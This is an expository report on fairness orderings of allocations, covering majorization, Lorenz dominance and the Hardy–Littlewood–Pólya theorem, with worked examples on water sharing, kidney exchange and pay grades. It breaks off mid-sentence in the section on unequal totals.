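# Majorization, Lorenz dominance and leximin: how fairness orderings of allocations relate

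## What does it mean to call one allocation fairer than another?

A fairness ordering is a rule for comparing ways of dividing something among several people. Majorization, Lorenz dominance and leximin are three such rules. They come up when a planner has to share out a limited good, such as income, bandwidth, water or places in a transplant scheme. Economists, starting with Max Lorenz, Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton in the early twentieth century, wanted to say when one income distribution is more unequal than another. From 1929, the mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya developed closely connected ideas in their work on inequalities between lists of numbers. Their results reached economics only in the late 1960s, according to Mosler's *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*.

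### From a division to a list of numbers

Suppose three farmers, A, B and C, depend on two wells. One well yields 3 units of water and serves A and C. The other yields 1 unit and serves only B. Half the water sent to C leaks out on the way, so each unit that reaches C uses 2 units from the well. If x_A, x_B and x_C are the amounts that reach the farmers, a division is possible when x_A + 2x_C ≤ 3, x_B ≤ 1 and no amount is negative. These constraints come from a numerical example in *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2009), which also discusses farmers and water lost in transit.

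The list x = (x_A, x_B, x_C) is an allocation vector, and the lists that the wells allow make up the feasible set. Equal shares, (1, 1, 1), are feasible and deliver 3 units in total. The allocation (3, 1, 0) is also feasible and delivers 4 units because nothing leaks, but C gets no water. The allocation (1.4, 1, 0.8) lies between them, with 3.2 units in total and 0.8 for C.

The entries of an allocation vector can also be probabilities. In kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, study lotteries over the possible sets of swaps, and their allocation vector lists each patient-donor pair's probability of taking part. In one example, pairs 1 and 2 can swap with each other, or pairs 2, 3 and 4 can swap in a ring, but not both. A lottery that picks the ring with probability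 p and the two-way swap otherwise gives the vector (1 − p, 1, p, p).

All of this requires numbers that can be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. Level comparisons establish whether A is at least as well off as C, unit comparisons establish how large A's gain from some change is relative to C's, and zero comparisons establish whether someone is above, at or below zero. Finding the worst-off person requires level comparisons, adding up what several people hold requires unit comparisons, and some of the welfare functions described below also require a meaningful zero. Litres of water can be compared in all three ways, but felt happiness is much harder to compare.

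People can benefit differently from equal amounts of water. Goel, Meyerson and Weber give an example in which two people share one unit of food. The first gets utility √x₁ from an amount x₁, and the second gets half of √x₂ from x₂. Splitting the food equally gives utilities of about 0.71 and 0.35. To equalize utility at about 0.45 each, the planner must give the first person one fifth of the food and the second four fifths. Whether the vector should record food or utility is a moral question that must be answered before applying any of the orders.

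Goel and colleagues record each person's gain in utility over receiving nothing. Adding a constant to one person's utility scale doesn't change that person's gain, so the planner needs only a common unit. They reasonably call the comparisons this requires "very limited", but the drawback is that a starving person and a well-fed one both start from zero. Ruling out comparisons altogether is worse because, by a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, if there are more than two alternatives and welfare is not comparable between people, the only rules that meet a short list of mild conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

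### Sorted vectors and prefix sums

If it does not matter who holds which amount, we can put the entries in increasing order to get the sorted vector, with entries x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ ... ≤ x(n). The prefix sum P_k(x) = x(1) + ... + x(k) is the total held by the k worst-off people. For (3, 1, 0) the sorted vector is (0, 1, 3), so P₁ = 0, P₂ = 0 + 1 = 1 and P₃ = 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

| Allocation (A, B, C) | Sorted vector | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
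|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1.4, 1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

P₁ is the amount held by the worst-off person and P_n is the total. Since x(k) = P_k − P_(k−1), the prefix sums determine all the amounts in the vector, but not who holds each one. P_k(x) is also the smallest total held by any group of k people.

### Orders, and two meanings of "best"

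The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as fair as y. The relation is a preorder if x ≽ x for every x, and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Goel and colleagues use the older name, quasi order. Two different vectors x and y can tie in a preorder, meaning that x ≽ y and y ≽ x. A partial order is a preorder in which no two different vectors tie. An order is complete if every two vectors x and y satisfy x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.

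The rule that x ≽ y when P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k gives a preorder on allocation vectors. It is not a partial order there, because the distinct vectors (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) tie, but it is one on sorted vectors. The rule is not complete. It does not rank (1, 1, 1) against (3, 1, 0), because the first has the larger P₁ and P₂ while the second has the larger P₃. Comparing minimums alone gives a complete order, but only by ignoring everyone except the worst-off.

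With an incomplete order, "the best allocation" can mean two things. A greatest element is a feasible x with x ≽ y for every feasible y, so it beats or ties with everything. An undominated element is a feasible x that no feasible y strictly beats. Using the prefix-sum rule:

- If only (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0) are available, neither beats the other, so both are undominated and neither is greatest.
- If (2, 2, 2) is available too, its prefix sums of 2, 4 and 6 beat both of the others, so it is greatest.

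The farmers' problem has no greatest element. A greatest element would have to give everyone at least 1 unit, to match (1, 1, 1), and give out at least 4 units in total, to match (3, 1, 0). But the total is at most 4 − x_C, so it can reach 4 only if C gets nothing.

Authors do not always distinguish the two meanings. Chang and colleagues define a "Lorenz dominant" vector as one that no other vector dominates, which means it is undominated. They then rely on the claim that such a vector maximizes every fairness measure in a whole class, which is true of a greatest element but not, in general, of an undominated one.

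### Three requirements

Most of the theory rests on three conditions that a relation ≽ might satisfy.

Anonymity means that the fairness ranking does not depend on who gets which amount. If y lists the same numbers as x in a different order, then x and y tie. Which well serves a farmer may still affect which allocations are feasible, but not how we judge them.

Under the strong Pareto principle, allocation x is strictly better than y if someone gets more and nobody gets less, that is, if x_i ≥ y_i for every person i and x_i > y_i for at least one. The weak form applies only when everyone gains. Comparing minimums satisfies the weak form but not the strong one, since going from (1, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 1) leaves the minimum at 1. Pure measures of inequality can violate both forms. Chang and colleagues point out that a lottery in which nobody receives a kidney has a Gini coefficient of 0, which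 means perfect equality on this standard index of inequality.

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle makes a fairness ordering favour equality. A progressive transfer moves an amount ε from person i to person j without loss, where x_i > x_j and 0 < ε < x_i − x_j, and leaves everyone else's amount unchanged. Under the principle, the new vector is at least as fair as the old one. Under the strict version, it is fairer. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, cited Pigou for the two-person case and extended it to any number of people. He assumed that everyone's welfare depends on income in the same way and that each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before.

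Definitions differ on how large the transfer may be. Dalton allowed any amount up to the full difference between the two people's holdings, and noted that transferring half the difference has the greatest effect. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) sets the limit at half. Given anonymity, the choice of limit doesn't matter. For example, if one person holds 5 and another holds 1, moving 3 units leaves them with 2 and 4. Moving 1 unit leaves them with 4 and 2, which is the same outcome with the names exchanged. Moving the full difference of 4 only swaps their holdings.

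One objection to the Pigou–Dalton principle is that a transfer that narrows the gap between two people can widen the gap between them and others. Starting from (1, 1, 9), a transfer of 2 units gives (1, 3, 7), which creates a gap between two people who were equally poor. Chen and Hooker describe a weaker condition, due to Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes, that avoids this problem. It considers only transfers that take equal amounts from everyone at or above some position in the ranking and give equal amounts to everyone at or below a lower one. Chen and Hooker also distinguish equality from fairness and decline to say that every welfare function should satisfy either condition. Majorization, Lorenz dominance and leximin all incorporate the stronger Pigou–Dalton principle, so anyone who rejects it has a reason to reject all three.

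Even together, the three requirements leave many pairs unranked. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, says that one vector fairly dominates another if a finite series of reorderings, progressive transfers and increases leads from the second to the first. So (0.02, 0.99) fairly dominates (0.01, 1), because moving 0.01 from the richer person to the poorer one turns the second vector into the first. But no such series connects (0.01, 1) and (0.02, 0.02) in either direction. The worst-off person has twice as much in the second vector, but the total is about 25 times as large in the first. Choosing between them requires a further judgment about how much of the total to give up to help the worst-off person.

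### Welfare functions

One way to make that judgment is with a welfare function, which assigns each allocation vector a single number U(x) and so ranks all of them. A function is concave if, for any x and y and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

U(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

The value of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' values. This is a general form of the law of diminishing returns.

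A welfare function U satisfies the weak transfer principle if it is concave and symmetric, meaning that swapping two people's amounts leaves its value unchanged. Let d = x_i − x_j, and let x′ be x with the amounts of persons i and j swapped. Moving ε from i to j produces the mixture (1 − ε/d)x + (ε/d)x′. By concavity, the welfare of this mixture is at least (1 − ε/d)U(x) + (ε/d)U(x′). This bound equals U(x) because U(x′) = U(x) by symmetry, so the transfer does not lower welfare.

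Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, call a function canonical if it is symmetric, concave, non-decreasing in each entry, and zero at the vector of zeros. The last condition makes ratios meaningful, because without it, adding a large enough constant to any welfare function would make every allocation seem to achieve nearly 100% of the best possible value. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (2025) applies essentially the same class of functions to fair signaling policies.

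Three canonical functions will recur:

- The sum, x₁ + ... + x_n, is the utilitarian measure.
- The minimum is the egalitarian measure, and maximizing it is the max-min rule.
- The geometric mean, (x₁x₂...x_n)^(1/n), ranks allocations by their product, known as Nash welfare. The product itself is not concave, which is why the root is there. If anyone gets nothing, the value is 0.

Every prefix sum is also canonical, because it is the smallest total held by any group of k people, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

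For the farmers, the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean are each highest at a different allocation. At (1, 1, 1), (1.4, 1, 0.8) and (3, 1, 0), the sums are 3, 3.2 and 4, the minimums are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the geometric means are 1, about 1.04 and 0. The sum and the minimum also fail the strict transfer principle, as Ogryczak notes. A transfer never changes the sum, and it changes the minimum only if the worst-off person receives it.

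### Which way the words point

Papers differ on which vector "majorizes" the other. In the classical usage, it is the more unequal one, so (3, 0, 0) majorizes (1, 1, 1). Mosler follows this usage, as do Goel and Meyerson and two recent papers on allocating resources that arrive over time, *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) and *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026). Chang and colleagues use the word for the more equal vector and warn that they are departing from convention. The vector that "Lorenz-dominates" is also normally the more equal one. Goel, Meyerson and Weber mistakenly reverse the direction at one point, where they describe progressive transfers as leading from the fairer allocation to the less fair one.

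The rest of this report uses the classical direction, in which "x is majorized by y" means that the totals are equal and P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k, so x is the more equal vector. When one vector "dominates" another, the dominating vector is always the fairer one.

The inequalities reverse when the entries are burdens, such as costs, delays or machine loads. The worst-off person then has the largest entry, so the sums start with the largest entries. Goel and Meyerson write S_k for the total of the k largest entries and look for allocations that keep every S_k small. The aim is to minimize convex functions, such as the maximum or the sum of squares, instead of maximizing concave ones.

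Ogryczak turns burdens into benefits by subtracting each one from a large number, which preserves the ranking but not the ratios. A delay of 2 seconds is twice a delay of 1 second, but subtracted from 100 they become 98 and 99, which differ by about 1%. A guarantee of coming within some factor of the best therefore has to be stated separately for burdens.

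## What does majorization say, and why do its definitions agree?

Three people can divide 12 units as y = (1, 3, 8) or as x = (3, 4, 5). The prefix sums are 1, 4 and 12 for y, and 3, 7 and 12 for x. The totals are equal and every prefix sum of x is at least as large as the corresponding prefix sum of y, so y majorizes x.

Majorization compares only vectors with equal totals, so it concerns how people share an amount, not how large it is. When a fixed total is divided among n people, every other division majorizes the equal one, because the k poorest people can never hold more than k/n of the total. Giving everything to one person majorizes every other division with no negative entries.

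### Four definitions and their history

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's theorem connects four ways of saying that x is at least as equal as y. For two vectors of the same length, these statements are equivalent:

1. The totals are equal, and P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k.
2. A finite series of progressive transfers leads from y to x, with reordering allowed.
3. x = Dy for some doubly stochastic matrix D, which is a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1.
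4. φ(x₁) + ... + φ(x_n) ≥ φ(y₁) + ... + φ(y_n) for every concave function φ of one variable.

According to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007), Robert Muirhead used the first condition for lists of whole numbers in work on symmetric algebraic expressions, and Lorenz used it to describe the distribution of wealth. In Muirhead's 1903 theorem, the lists are exponents. For example, (2, 0) majorizes (1, 1), so a² + b² ≥ 2ab for positive a and b. Issai Schur showed in 1923 that the third statement implies the fourth. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved the converse in 1929 and introduced the word "majorization" in their 1934 book *Inequalities*.

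The step from the first statement to the fourth is often named after Jovan Karamata, who published it in 1932. Kadelburg, Đukić and colleagues (2005) use that name in *Inequalities of Karamata, Schur and Muirhead, and Some Applications* and apply the result to problems from mathematical olympiads. Credit for these ideas is scattered because people often rediscovered them. Arnold (2008) recalls that before Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin's 1979 book on majorization, many researchers did not know of the work in other fields and gave the same concepts new names.

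The proof below shows that the first statement implies the second, the second implies the third, the third implies the fourth, and the fourth implies the first, so all four are equivalent.

### From prefix sums to transfers

Put both vectors in increasing order. Let z be the current vector, which starts out equal to y, and leave its entries in their places from now on, even if they stop being in order. At every stage, the first k entries of z will add up to no more than the first k entries of x, for every k. Repeat these steps until z equals x:

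1. Find the first place i where z and x differ. The earlier entries match, so z_i must be smaller than x_i.
2. Find the first place j where z_j is larger than x_j. There must be one because the totals are equal, and it comes after i.
3. Move δ from j to i, where δ is the smaller of x_i − z_i and z_j − x_j.

Since z_i < x_i ≤ x_j < z_j, the gap between the two people is at least 2δ. The transfer therefore moves at most half the gap and is progressive even under the strictest definition in the previous section. It also preserves the condition on the sums. Before place j, every entry of z is still no larger than the matching entry of x. From place j onwards the sums don't change, because they include both the giver and the receiver.

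Each transfer brings at least one entry to its final value and doesn't change any that already match. The last transfer does this for two entries, so n − 1 transfers are always enough.

In the example, the first person is 2 units short of the target and the third has 3 too many. Moving 2 units from the third person to the first turns (1, 3, 8) into (3, 3, 6), and moving 1 more from the third to the second gives (3, 4, 5). The prefix sums go from 1, 4, 12 to 3, 6, 12 and then to 3, 7, 12.

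Nathanson (2021), in *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1*, instead always pairs the richest person who needs more with the nearest richer person who has too much. This keeps the vector in order, and in this example it passes through (1, 4, 7). *Hunter's positivity theorem and random vector norms* (2024) uses induction. One transfer sets the largest entry to its target, and the same argument then applies to the remaining n − 1 entries. *Unitarily invariant norms* (2026) gives a similar proof.

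The transfers are a way to compare two vectors. They don't have to be possible in practice, and the intermediate vectors need not be feasible. The farmers in the previous section cannot send water from one well to the other, but we can still ask whether one feasible allocation is majorized by another.

### From transfers to averages

As in the previous section, a transfer of ε from one person to another who has d less gives each of them a weighted average of their old amounts, with weight 1 − ε/d on their own and ε/d on the other's. The matrix for this transfer has those weights in the two people's rows and columns, and leaves everyone else's amount unchanged. Each of its rows and columns adds up to 1.

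For the first transfer in the example, d = 7 and ε = 2, so the weights are 5/7 and 2/7. The poorest person ends up with (5/7) × 1 + (2/7) × 8 = 3. For the second transfer, d = 3 and ε = 1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying the two matrices gives the matrix D for the whole change. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic, so D is too, as is the matrix for any finite sequence of transfers.

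| New amount | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15/21 | 0 | 6/21 |
| 4 | 2/21 | 14/21 | 5/21 |
| 5 | 4/21 | 7/21 | 10/21 |

The second row, for instance, gives (2 × 1 + 14 × 3 + 5 × 8)/21 = 84/21 = 4.

Mosler reads the entry in row i and column j as the share of person j's income that goes to person i. Each column adds up to 1, so total income stays the same, and each row adds up to 1, so each new income is an average of the old ones. Both conditions are needed, because with only the column condition everyone could give all their income to one person, and with only the row condition everyone could receive 8, the largest of the old incomes. The direction is easy to get wrong. *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* prints the theorem with the two vectors exchanged, which would make (1, 3, 8) an average of (3, 4, 5), even though no average of 3, 4 and 5 can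 be as large as 8.

D is not unique. The route through (1, 4, 7) gives a matrix with rows (10, 1, 4)/15, (0, 12, 3)/15 and (5, 2, 8)/15, which also turns (1, 3, 8) into (3, 4, 5). In 1984, Richard Brualdi described the full set of such matrices for a given pair of vectors. *Measurement of Inequality with a Finite Number of Pay States* (Abul Naga, 2016) builds on that work.

There is also a way to read D as a lottery. Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946 that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder a vector. So x is majorized by y exactly when x is a weighted average of reorderings of y, a result due to Richard Rado. For the matrix in the table,

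(3, 4, 5) = (10/21)(1, 3, 8) + (5/21)(1, 8, 3) + (4/21)(8, 3, 1) + (2/21)(8, 1, 3).

If a lottery picks one of these four vectors with these probabilities, the three people's expected amounts are 3, 4 and 5 units. But whichever vector it picks, someone gets 8 and someone gets 1. When the entries of an allocation vector are expected amounts, majorization measures how equal those amounts are, but not the inequality that remains after the draw.

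Mirsky (1958), in *Proofs of Two Theorems on Doubly-Stochastic Matrices*, uses the reorderings to prove that majorization implies the existence of D. The vectors that doubly stochastic matrices can produce from y form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. It contains all the reorderings of y, so it also contains their weighted averages, and Rado had shown that x is one of these. This proof is shorter than building the transfers, but it does not construct D explicitly.

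### From averages to concave functions

Suppose that x = Dy, and write d_ij for the entries of D. Each x_i is the average of the y_j with weights d_ij, and a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values:

φ(x_i) ≥ d_i1 φ(y₁) + ... + d_in φ(y_n).

When we add these inequalities over all i, each φ(y_j) on the right is multiplied by the sum of the weights in column j, which is 1. The right side is therefore φ(y₁) + ... + φ(y_n), which proves the fourth statement. For example, with φ(a) = √a, the sum is about 5.56 for (1, 3, 8), 5.91 for (3, 3, 6) and 5.97 for (3, 4, 5).

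Mosler describes one interpretation of such sums, in which an observer expects to occupy each position in society with equal probability and judges a distribution by expected utility. A concave φ means that the observer is averse to risk, so the fourth statement means that every such risk-averse observer likes x at least as much as y.

The theorem also applies to burdens, with convex functions. *A Characterization of Simultaneous Optimization, Majorization, and (Bi-)Submodular Polyhedra* (Schoot Uiterkamp, 2024) gives the example of choosing processor speeds. Energy use is a convex function of speed, but the exact function depends on the processor and is generally unknown. If one list of speeds majorizes another, the second list uses no more energy than the first on any processor whose total energy use is found by applying the same convex function to each speed and adding the results.

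### Why a single kind of concave function is enough

It remains to get from concave functions back to prefix sums. Two linear functions, φ(a) = a and φ(a) = −a, are both concave, so the fourth statement implies that the totals are equal. For the rest, only functions of the form min(a, t) are needed. Such a function counts each person's amount up to a cap t and ignores anything above it. Write

M_t(x) = min(x₁, t) + ... + min(x_n, t).

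If t is a poverty line, nt − M_t(x) is the total amount by which poor people fall short of it. A larger M_t therefore means a smaller total shortfall.

Goel and Meyerson use these sums to compute prefix sums by linear programming, through the formula

P_k(x) = the largest value, over all t, of M_t(x) − (n − k)t.

To see why it holds, split the people into the k poorest and the other n − k. The k poorest contribute at most P_k(x) to M_t(x), and each of the others contributes at most t. So M_t(x) − (n − k)t never exceeds P_k(x). The two are equal when t = x(k), since the k poorest then contribute their full amounts and the others contribute exactly t each.

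Now set t = y(k). By the fourth statement, M_t(x) ≥ M_t(y), and therefore

P_k(x) ≥ M_t(x) − (n − k)t ≥ M_t(y) − (n − k)t = P_k(y).

This completes the cycle of implications. In the example with k = 2, we set t = 3. M₃ is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for y and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 for x. Subtracting 3 from each gives P₂(y) = 4 and P₂(x) ≥ 6. The actual value of P₂(x) is 7.

The capped functions are also the building blocks of all the other concave functions. Only the values of φ at the amounts in x and y matter, so we can join those points with straight lines. The resulting curve bends downwards at certain amounts t₁, t₂, ..., and equals a constant, plus a multiple of a, plus a sum of terms c_m min(a, t_m). Each c_m is the drop in slope at t_m and is never negative. The constant and the multiple of a contribute equally to both sums because x and y have equal length and equal totals. What remains is

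[φ(x₁) + ... + φ(x_n)] − [φ(y₁) + ... + φ(y_n)] = c₁[M_t₁(x) − M_t₁(y)] + c₂[M_t₂(x) − M_t₂(y)] + ...

For the square root and our two vectors, the slope drops by about 0.098 at 3, 0.032 at 4 and 0.039 at 5. The differences in M_t at those amounts are 2, 3 and 3. Their sum, weighted by the slope drops, is about 0.41, which matches the difference between 5.97 and 5.56. Choosing a concave function therefore means choosing how much weight to put on each possible poverty line, and majorization holds when x does at least as well as y at all of them. *Matrices doubly stochastic by blocks* uses the corresponding decomposition of convex functions, with an integral in place of the sum, to find exactly which convex functions give x and y the same value.

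### Schur-concave functions

Many measures of welfare and inequality are not sums of φ(x_i). A function U is Schur-concave if U(x) ≥ U(y) whenever x is majorized by y. It is Schur-convex if U(x) ≤ U(y) instead, as a measure of inequality should be. By the theorem, U is Schur-concave exactly when it is symmetric and never falls after a progressive transfer. Schur-concavity implies symmetry because two reorderings of the same vector majorize each other, so U must have the same value at both.

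When U is symmetric and has continuous derivatives, those derivatives give a simple test for Schur-concavity. A small transfer from i to j changes U at the rate ∂U/∂x_j − ∂U/∂x_i, so U is Schur-concave exactly when a small extra amount never adds more to U by going to the richer of two people. Schur proved this condition necessary, and Alexander Ostrowski later proved it sufficient.

Every symmetric concave function is Schur-concave, as the previous section's argument about transfers implies, but not every Schur-concave function is concave. The product x₁x₂...x_n passes the derivative test for positive amounts, because its derivative with respect to x_i is the product divided by x_i, which is smaller for richer people. It is not concave, since doubling everyone's amount multiplies it by 2ⁿ. The sum of the products of all pairs is also Schur-concave but not concave. It rises as amounts become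 more equal, from 35 for (1, 3, 8) to 45 for (3, 3, 6) and 47 for (3, 4, 5). Both functions are elementary symmetric polynomials, which *Majorisation with applications to the calculus of variations* gives as its main example of Schur-concave functions outside the usual class.

Some Schur-concave functions make no sense as measures of welfare, because Schur-concavity restricts how a function responds to redistribution but not how it responds to growth. Transfers do not change the total, so any function of the total alone is Schur-concave, even one that is lowest when the total is 12 and rises as the total moves away from 12.

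Yet the larger class produces the same order. If the sum of φ(x_i) is at least the sum of φ(y_i) for every concave φ, then transfers lead from y to x, so every Schur-concave function is at least as high at x as at y. Mosler lists several classes between these two, including the symmetric concave functions, all of which produce this order. So a planner who is unsure which of these classes contains the right welfare function can use majorization without deciding.

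The best-known indices of dispersion all respect the order when totals are equal:

- **Variance.** A transfer of ε across a gap of d lowers the sum of squares by 2ε(d − ε), so the variance falls.
- **Gini coefficient.** This is the sum of the differences between all pairs of people, divided by nT, where T is the total. The sum of the differences equals (n − 1)T − 2(P₁ + ... + P_(n−1)), so the Gini coefficient falls when any of these prefix sums rises and none falls.
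- **Entropy.** If p_i = x_i/T is person i's share, entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + ... + p_n ln p_n). The function −p ln p is concave, so entropy rises with equality. The Theil index of inequality is ln n minus the entropy.

| Vector | P₁, P₂, P₃ | Sum of √x_i | Product | Variance | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 8) | 1, 4, 12 | 5.56 | 24 | 8.67 | 0.389 | 0.824 |
| (3, 3, 6) | 3, 6, 12 | 5.91 | 54 | 2.00 | 0.167 | 1.040 |
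| (3, 4, 5) | 3, 7, 12 | 5.97 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 1.078 |

The Gini coefficient also shows how wide the class is, because its negative is Schur-concave but not concave. For two people with 1 and s units, where s > 1, the coefficient equals (s − 1)/(2(s + 1)), which is concave in s, so the coefficient is not convex.

Variance, Gini and entropy all respond strictly to every progressive transfer. Mosler notes that the average distance from the mean does not, because it is unchanged by transfers between two people who both remain above the mean. The variance of the logarithms of income, which economists often use, fails even the weak test. For incomes of (1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 30), it is about 1.91. If the richest person gives 10 to the second richest, both have 20, and the variance of the logarithms rises to about 1.99.

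### When prefix sums cross

Nathanson gives two vectors with equal totals that majorization cannot rank: (1, 5, 7) and (2, 3, 8), written in increasing order. Their prefix sums are 1, 6, 13 and 2, 5, 13, so the poorest person has more in the second vector, but the poorest two together have more in the first.

Reasonable welfare functions rank this pair differently. The geometric mean is about 3.27 for (1, 5, 7) and 3.63 for (2, 3, 8), so it ranks the second higher. If each person's welfare from an amount a is instead 16a − a², which rises up to 8 units but by less with each further unit, the total is 133 for (1, 5, 7) and 131 for (2, 3, 8), so this function ranks the first higher. Both functions are symmetric and concave, and both increase with everyone's amount over this range. The Gini coefficient is the same for the two vectors.

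The geometric mean and the quadratic function disagree because they weight the poverty lines differently. For t between 1 and 4, M_t is higher for (2, 3, 8), and for t between 4 and 8 it is higher for (1, 5, 7). The geometric mean ranks vectors by the sum of logarithms, and the logarithm curves most sharply at small amounts, so most of the weight falls on the low lines. The quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so it weights all the lines equally. Such a disagreement is possible whenever prefix sums cross, because the theorem then guarantees that one concave function favours the first vector and another favours the second.

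A tie on a popular inequality index doesn't show that two distributions are equally fair. The distributions (1, 4, 4) and (2, 2, 5) have the same variance and the same Gini coefficient, but their prefix sums are 1, 5, 9 and 2, 4, 9, so neither majorizes the other.

Whether two allocations' prefix sums cross also depends on the exact amounts, not just on who ranks above whom. Abul Naga considers an organization with six pay grades and two groups of four employees, one in grades 2, 3, 5 and 5 and the other in grades 1, 4, 4 and 6. If the grades pay 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the first group's pay is (2, 3, 5, 5), which is majorized by the second group's (1, 4, 4, 6). If the grades pay 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4, 6 and 7, the groups receive (1.5, 2.5, 6, 6) and (1, 4, 4, 7). The totals are again equal, at 16, and nobody has changed grade. The poorest person still has more in the first group than in the second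 (1.5 against 1), but the poorest two together now have less (4 against 5), so majorization no longer ranks the groups.

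## What changes when the totals differ?

Majorization cannot rank (1, 3, 8) against (3, 4, 6), because the first vector adds up to 12 and the second to 13. Totals differ in most practical comparisons. Countries have different average incomes, for example, and the farmers' three allocations deliver different amounts of water. Majorization can be extended to such cases in two ways, which can give opposite rankings. One divides each vector by its total and compares the shares. The other keeps the amounts and drops the condition that the totals match.

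### How to read a Lorenz curve

In 1905 Lorenz proposed a curve to show how concentrated wealth is. For each k from 0 to n, it plots the share of the total that the k poorest people hold, P_k(x)/P_n(x), against their share of the population, k/n, and joins the points with straight lines. For (1, 3, 8), the poorest third holds about 8% of the total and the poorest two thirds hold about 33%. For (3, 4, 5), the figures are 25% and about 58%.

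If everyone has the same amount, the curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Otherwise it lies below the diagonal. The slope of the k-th segment is x(k) divided by the mean, so the curve steepens from left to right, and the gap below the diagonal widens until the curve reaches the people with more than the mean. Goel and colleagues quote Lorenz's rule for reading the curve, "as the bow is bent, concentration increases". The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. For (1, 3, 8) that area is about 0.194, which gives the coefficient of 0.389 found earlier.

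A Lorenz curve describes one resource at a time. *Lorenz Map, Inequality Ordering and Curves Based on Multidimensional Rearrangements* (Fan, Henry and colleagues, 2022) compares two societies with two resources each. In the first society, half the people own all of both resources. In the second, half own all of one resource and the other half own all of the other. The two societies have the same pair of Lorenz curves, although the first is plainly more unequal.

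### Shares or amounts

Vector x relative-Lorenz-dominates y if its Lorenz curve is nowhere below y's, that is, if

P_k(x)/P_n(x) ≥ P_k(y)/P_n(y) for every k.

Shares always add up to 1, so relative Lorenz dominance is majorization applied to the shares. It ignores the size of the total, so (1, 3, 8) ties with (10, 30, 80). In the farmers' problem, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) ties with (1, 1, 1), even though the first leaves most of the water in the wells. A planner can therefore use relative Lorenz dominance to describe inequality, but not to decide which feasible allocation to choose.

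The Lorenz curve requires a positive total. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, point out that the curve does not exist when the mean is zero and is concave instead of convex when the mean is negative. As an example of negative entries in practice, they cite a study of Israeli kibbutzim, some of which had negative income or wealth in some years.

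The generalized Lorenz curve avoids both problems. Its height at k/n is P_k(x)/n, which is the height of the ordinary Lorenz curve multiplied by the mean, so it ends at the mean instead of at 1. When x and y are allocations to the same number of people, x generalized-Lorenz-dominates y if P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k.

The relative and generalized Lorenz orders rank (1, 1) and (1, 3) in opposite ways. The poorer person has half of the total in (1, 1) and a quarter in (1, 3), so (1, 1) relative-Lorenz-dominates (1, 3). The prefix sums are 1 and 2 for (1, 1), and 1 and 4 for (1, 3), so (1, 3) generalized-Lorenz-dominates (1, 1). Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 3) gives one person 2 more units and takes nothing from the other, yet the relative order ranks (1, 3) lower, which violates the strong Pareto principle. The relative order also violates the weak Pareto principle, since it ranks (1, 1) above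 (2, 4), where both people have more. The generalized order always satisfies the strong principle, because a gain for one person with no loss to anyone raises P_n and lowers no other prefix sum.

Opposite verdicts can occur only when the more unequal vector has the larger total. If x has the higher Lorenz curve and at least as large a total, then multiplying shares by totals gives P_k(x) ≥ P_k(y) for every k, so the two orders agree. Otherwise, each order can rank pairs that the other cannot:

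- (3, 4, 5) has a higher Lorenz curve than (2, 6, 16), but their prefix sums, 3, 7, 12 and 2, 8, 24, cross.
- The Lorenz curves of (1, 5, 7) and (2, 3, 8) cross, as the previous section's prefix sums showed. If everyone in the second vector receives 20% more, the Lorenz curves don't change. But the prefix sums of the second vector rise to 2.4, 6 and 15.6, which are at least as large as the first vector's 1, 6 and 13.

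Absolute Lorenz dominance removes the size of the total by subtracting the mean from every entry, instead of dividing by it, and then applies majorization. Relative inequality is unchanged when everyone's income doubles, while absolute inequality is unchanged when everyone receives the same extra amount. The relative version ranks (10, 14) as more equal than (1, 3) because the poorer person's share is 42% rather than 25%. The absolute version ranks (1, 3) as more equal because the gap between the two people is 2 units rather than 4. Mosler reports that Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist", and that Dalton rejected the absolute view because he thought equal additions to all incomes should reduce inequality. When the totals are equal, the relative, absolute and generalized orders all coincide with majorization.

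### The theorem for unequal totals

The Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem needs only one change to cover unequal totals: the concave functions must be non-decreasing. For two vectors of the same length, x generalized-Lorenz-dominates y exactly when

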